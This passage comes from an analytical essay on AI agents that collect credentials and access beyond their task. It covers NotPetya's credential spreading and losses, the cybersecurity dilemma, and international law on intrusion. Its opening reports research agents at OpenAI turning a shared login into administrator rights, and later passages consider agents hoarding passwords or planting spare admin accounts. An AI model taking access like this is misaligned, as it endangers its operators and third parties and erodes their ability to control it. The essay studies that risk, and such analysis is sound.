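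Sharing a credential also makes an intrusion harder to investigate. Hugging Face's access broker used one credential for many clusters, and as Delinea notes, an investigator can't tell from such a credential which cluster used it. The owner then has to check all of them. At OpenAI, many research jobs also shared one Artifactory login by design, and in June the company's agents found a way to turn that login into administrator rights.

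The design of the victim's systems doesn't excuse the agent, but it makes harm a poor measure of how much access the agent tends to take. An agent that reads one badly organised store can endanger more people than one that searches fifty well-organised ones.

### NotPetya

The best-known case of stolen credentials spreading damage to outsiders is NotPetya, which did not involve AI. On 27 June 2017, attackers distributed this destructive software through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya copied credentials from each infected machine's memory and tried them on other machines in the network. It also exploited flaws in Windows, but a machine with those flaws fixed could still be infected if its password was in the memory of an already infected machine.

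Microsoft's account from that day, *New ransomware, old techniques*, reported that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine had encountered NotPetya and that infections had appeared in 64 other countries. *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History* (2018), by the journalist Andy Greenberg, traced the infection of the Danish shipping company Maersk to a single computer, on which an executive in Odesa had asked for M.E.Doc. NotPetya spread from there through Maersk's worldwide network and stopped work at many of its ports.

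Greenberg collected these estimates of the losses:

| Company | Loss, millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| Merck, pharmaceuticals | 870 |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | 400 |
| Saint-Gobain, building materials | 384 |
| Maersk, shipping | 300 |
| Mondelēz, food | 188 |
| Reckitt Benckiser, consumer goods | 129 |

These six losses total about $2.3 billion. The commonly cited total of $10 billion is a White House estimate that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to Greenberg. It is much less certain than the company figures because it covers thousands of victims that never published their losses. In February 2018 the White House publicly blamed the Russian military for the attack and said only that it caused billions of dollars in damage.

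The White House described the attack as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, which suggests that Maersk and Merck were unintended victims. Some security researchers suspect instead that the attackers were content to hurt any foreign company that did business in Ukraine, in which case some of the damage abroad was intended.

NotPetya shows how little the original foothold limits the harm once destructive code can use every credential it finds. It doesn't show what happens when an intruder collects passwords and leaves them alone, because it was designed to spread and used credentials as soon as it found them. In the 200-machine example, it belongs in the last row of the table, with an error rate near 100%, because its purpose was to damage each machine. An agent that had quietly gathered the same credentials at Maersk would have had much of the same reach, and one decision to use them,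 or one leak, could have led to similar damage.

### When spying looks like preparation for war

Access can cause trouble between states even if nobody uses it. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains this problem by building on the security dilemma, an older idea in international relations in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe.

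Buchanan argues that an attacker has to get into a target's network and learn how it works well before a serious cyberattack, so a state that wants the option of attacking in a crisis has to break in during peacetime. A state may also break into foreign networks for defense, to learn what its rivals are planning. Both kinds of intruder enter quietly, explore and collect credentials. A government that finds an intruder in its network can't be sure which kind it is, and one that came only to collect intelligence could later use the same access to attack. The government may therefore prepare for the worst, perhaps by breaking into the other state's networks in return.

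One objection is that cyberattacks seldom threaten a state's survival, so misreading one is less dangerous than it would be with missiles. There is some evidence of restraint. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) that Americans were less willing to support retaliation by force when an attack was digital, even if they judged the damage comparable. But their survey asked the public about attacks that had already happened, so it doesn't show how a government would react to discovering an intruder in its power grid during a crisis.

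Defenders can sometimes tell espionage from preparation for sabotage by what the intruder takes. American agencies judged that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption partly because its choice of targets didn't fit ordinary espionage. This kind of inference works only if spies usually leave alone the things that saboteurs want.

Agents that collect access by habit would make stolen credentials a weaker sign of a planned attack. Suppose a government finds 100 intrusions, of which 10 are preparation for an attack and 90 are espionage. The saboteurs take administrator credentials for control systems in 80% of their intrusions, and the spies do so in 10%. The government would see this sign in 8 sabotage cases and 9 espionage cases, so an alarm would be correct about half the time. Now suppose the spies switch to agents that take those credentials in 60% of intrusions, because they take most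 of what they find. The sign would appear in the same 8 sabotage cases but in 54 espionage cases. The government would have to react to many false alarms or start ignoring real ones.

The strongest reason for a state to limit what its agents collect, even if it trusts them never to damage anything, is that surplus access makes espionage harder for a rival to recognise. If an agent takes the password to a substation, the rival may think the state is preparing an attack.

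### The law on access without damage

In most countries, breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not the intruder damages anything. International law on hacking between states is more permissive. The most complete guide to it is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. Governments and lawyers often refer to the manual, though it isn't legally binding.

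Under the manual, peacetime espionage by computer doesn't in itself violate international law, although the way a state carries it out might. Copying a password file from another country would normally be permitted. The experts disagreed about whether severity alone could make a remote theft unlawful, and most thought it couldn't.

They also considered sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. They agreed that causing physical damage from abroad violates it, and that disabling equipment can too. They disagreed about less serious effects. Some thought that planting malicious software or installing a backdoor was a violation even if nothing stopped working. On that view, an agent that copies a database stays within the rules for espionage, but it may not if it also creates a spare administrator account for itself.

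Governments also disagree about this. In a 2018 speech, Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, said he wasn't persuaded that sovereignty creates a separate rule against such operations. But in 2019, France's armed forces ministry said that an intrusion into French systems could itself breach French sovereignty.

Access without damage is even further from justifying force in self-defence, which requires an armed attack that has happened or is imminent. The manual considers an attack imminent only when the intruder has decided to attack and must soon act or lose the chance, not when it is merely acquiring the ability to attack later. An agent that keeps an administrator's password in case it becomes useful has given its state only that ability, so the victim has no lawful ground to respond with force. But the test depends on whether another government has decided to attack, and the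 victim usually sees only the stolen password.
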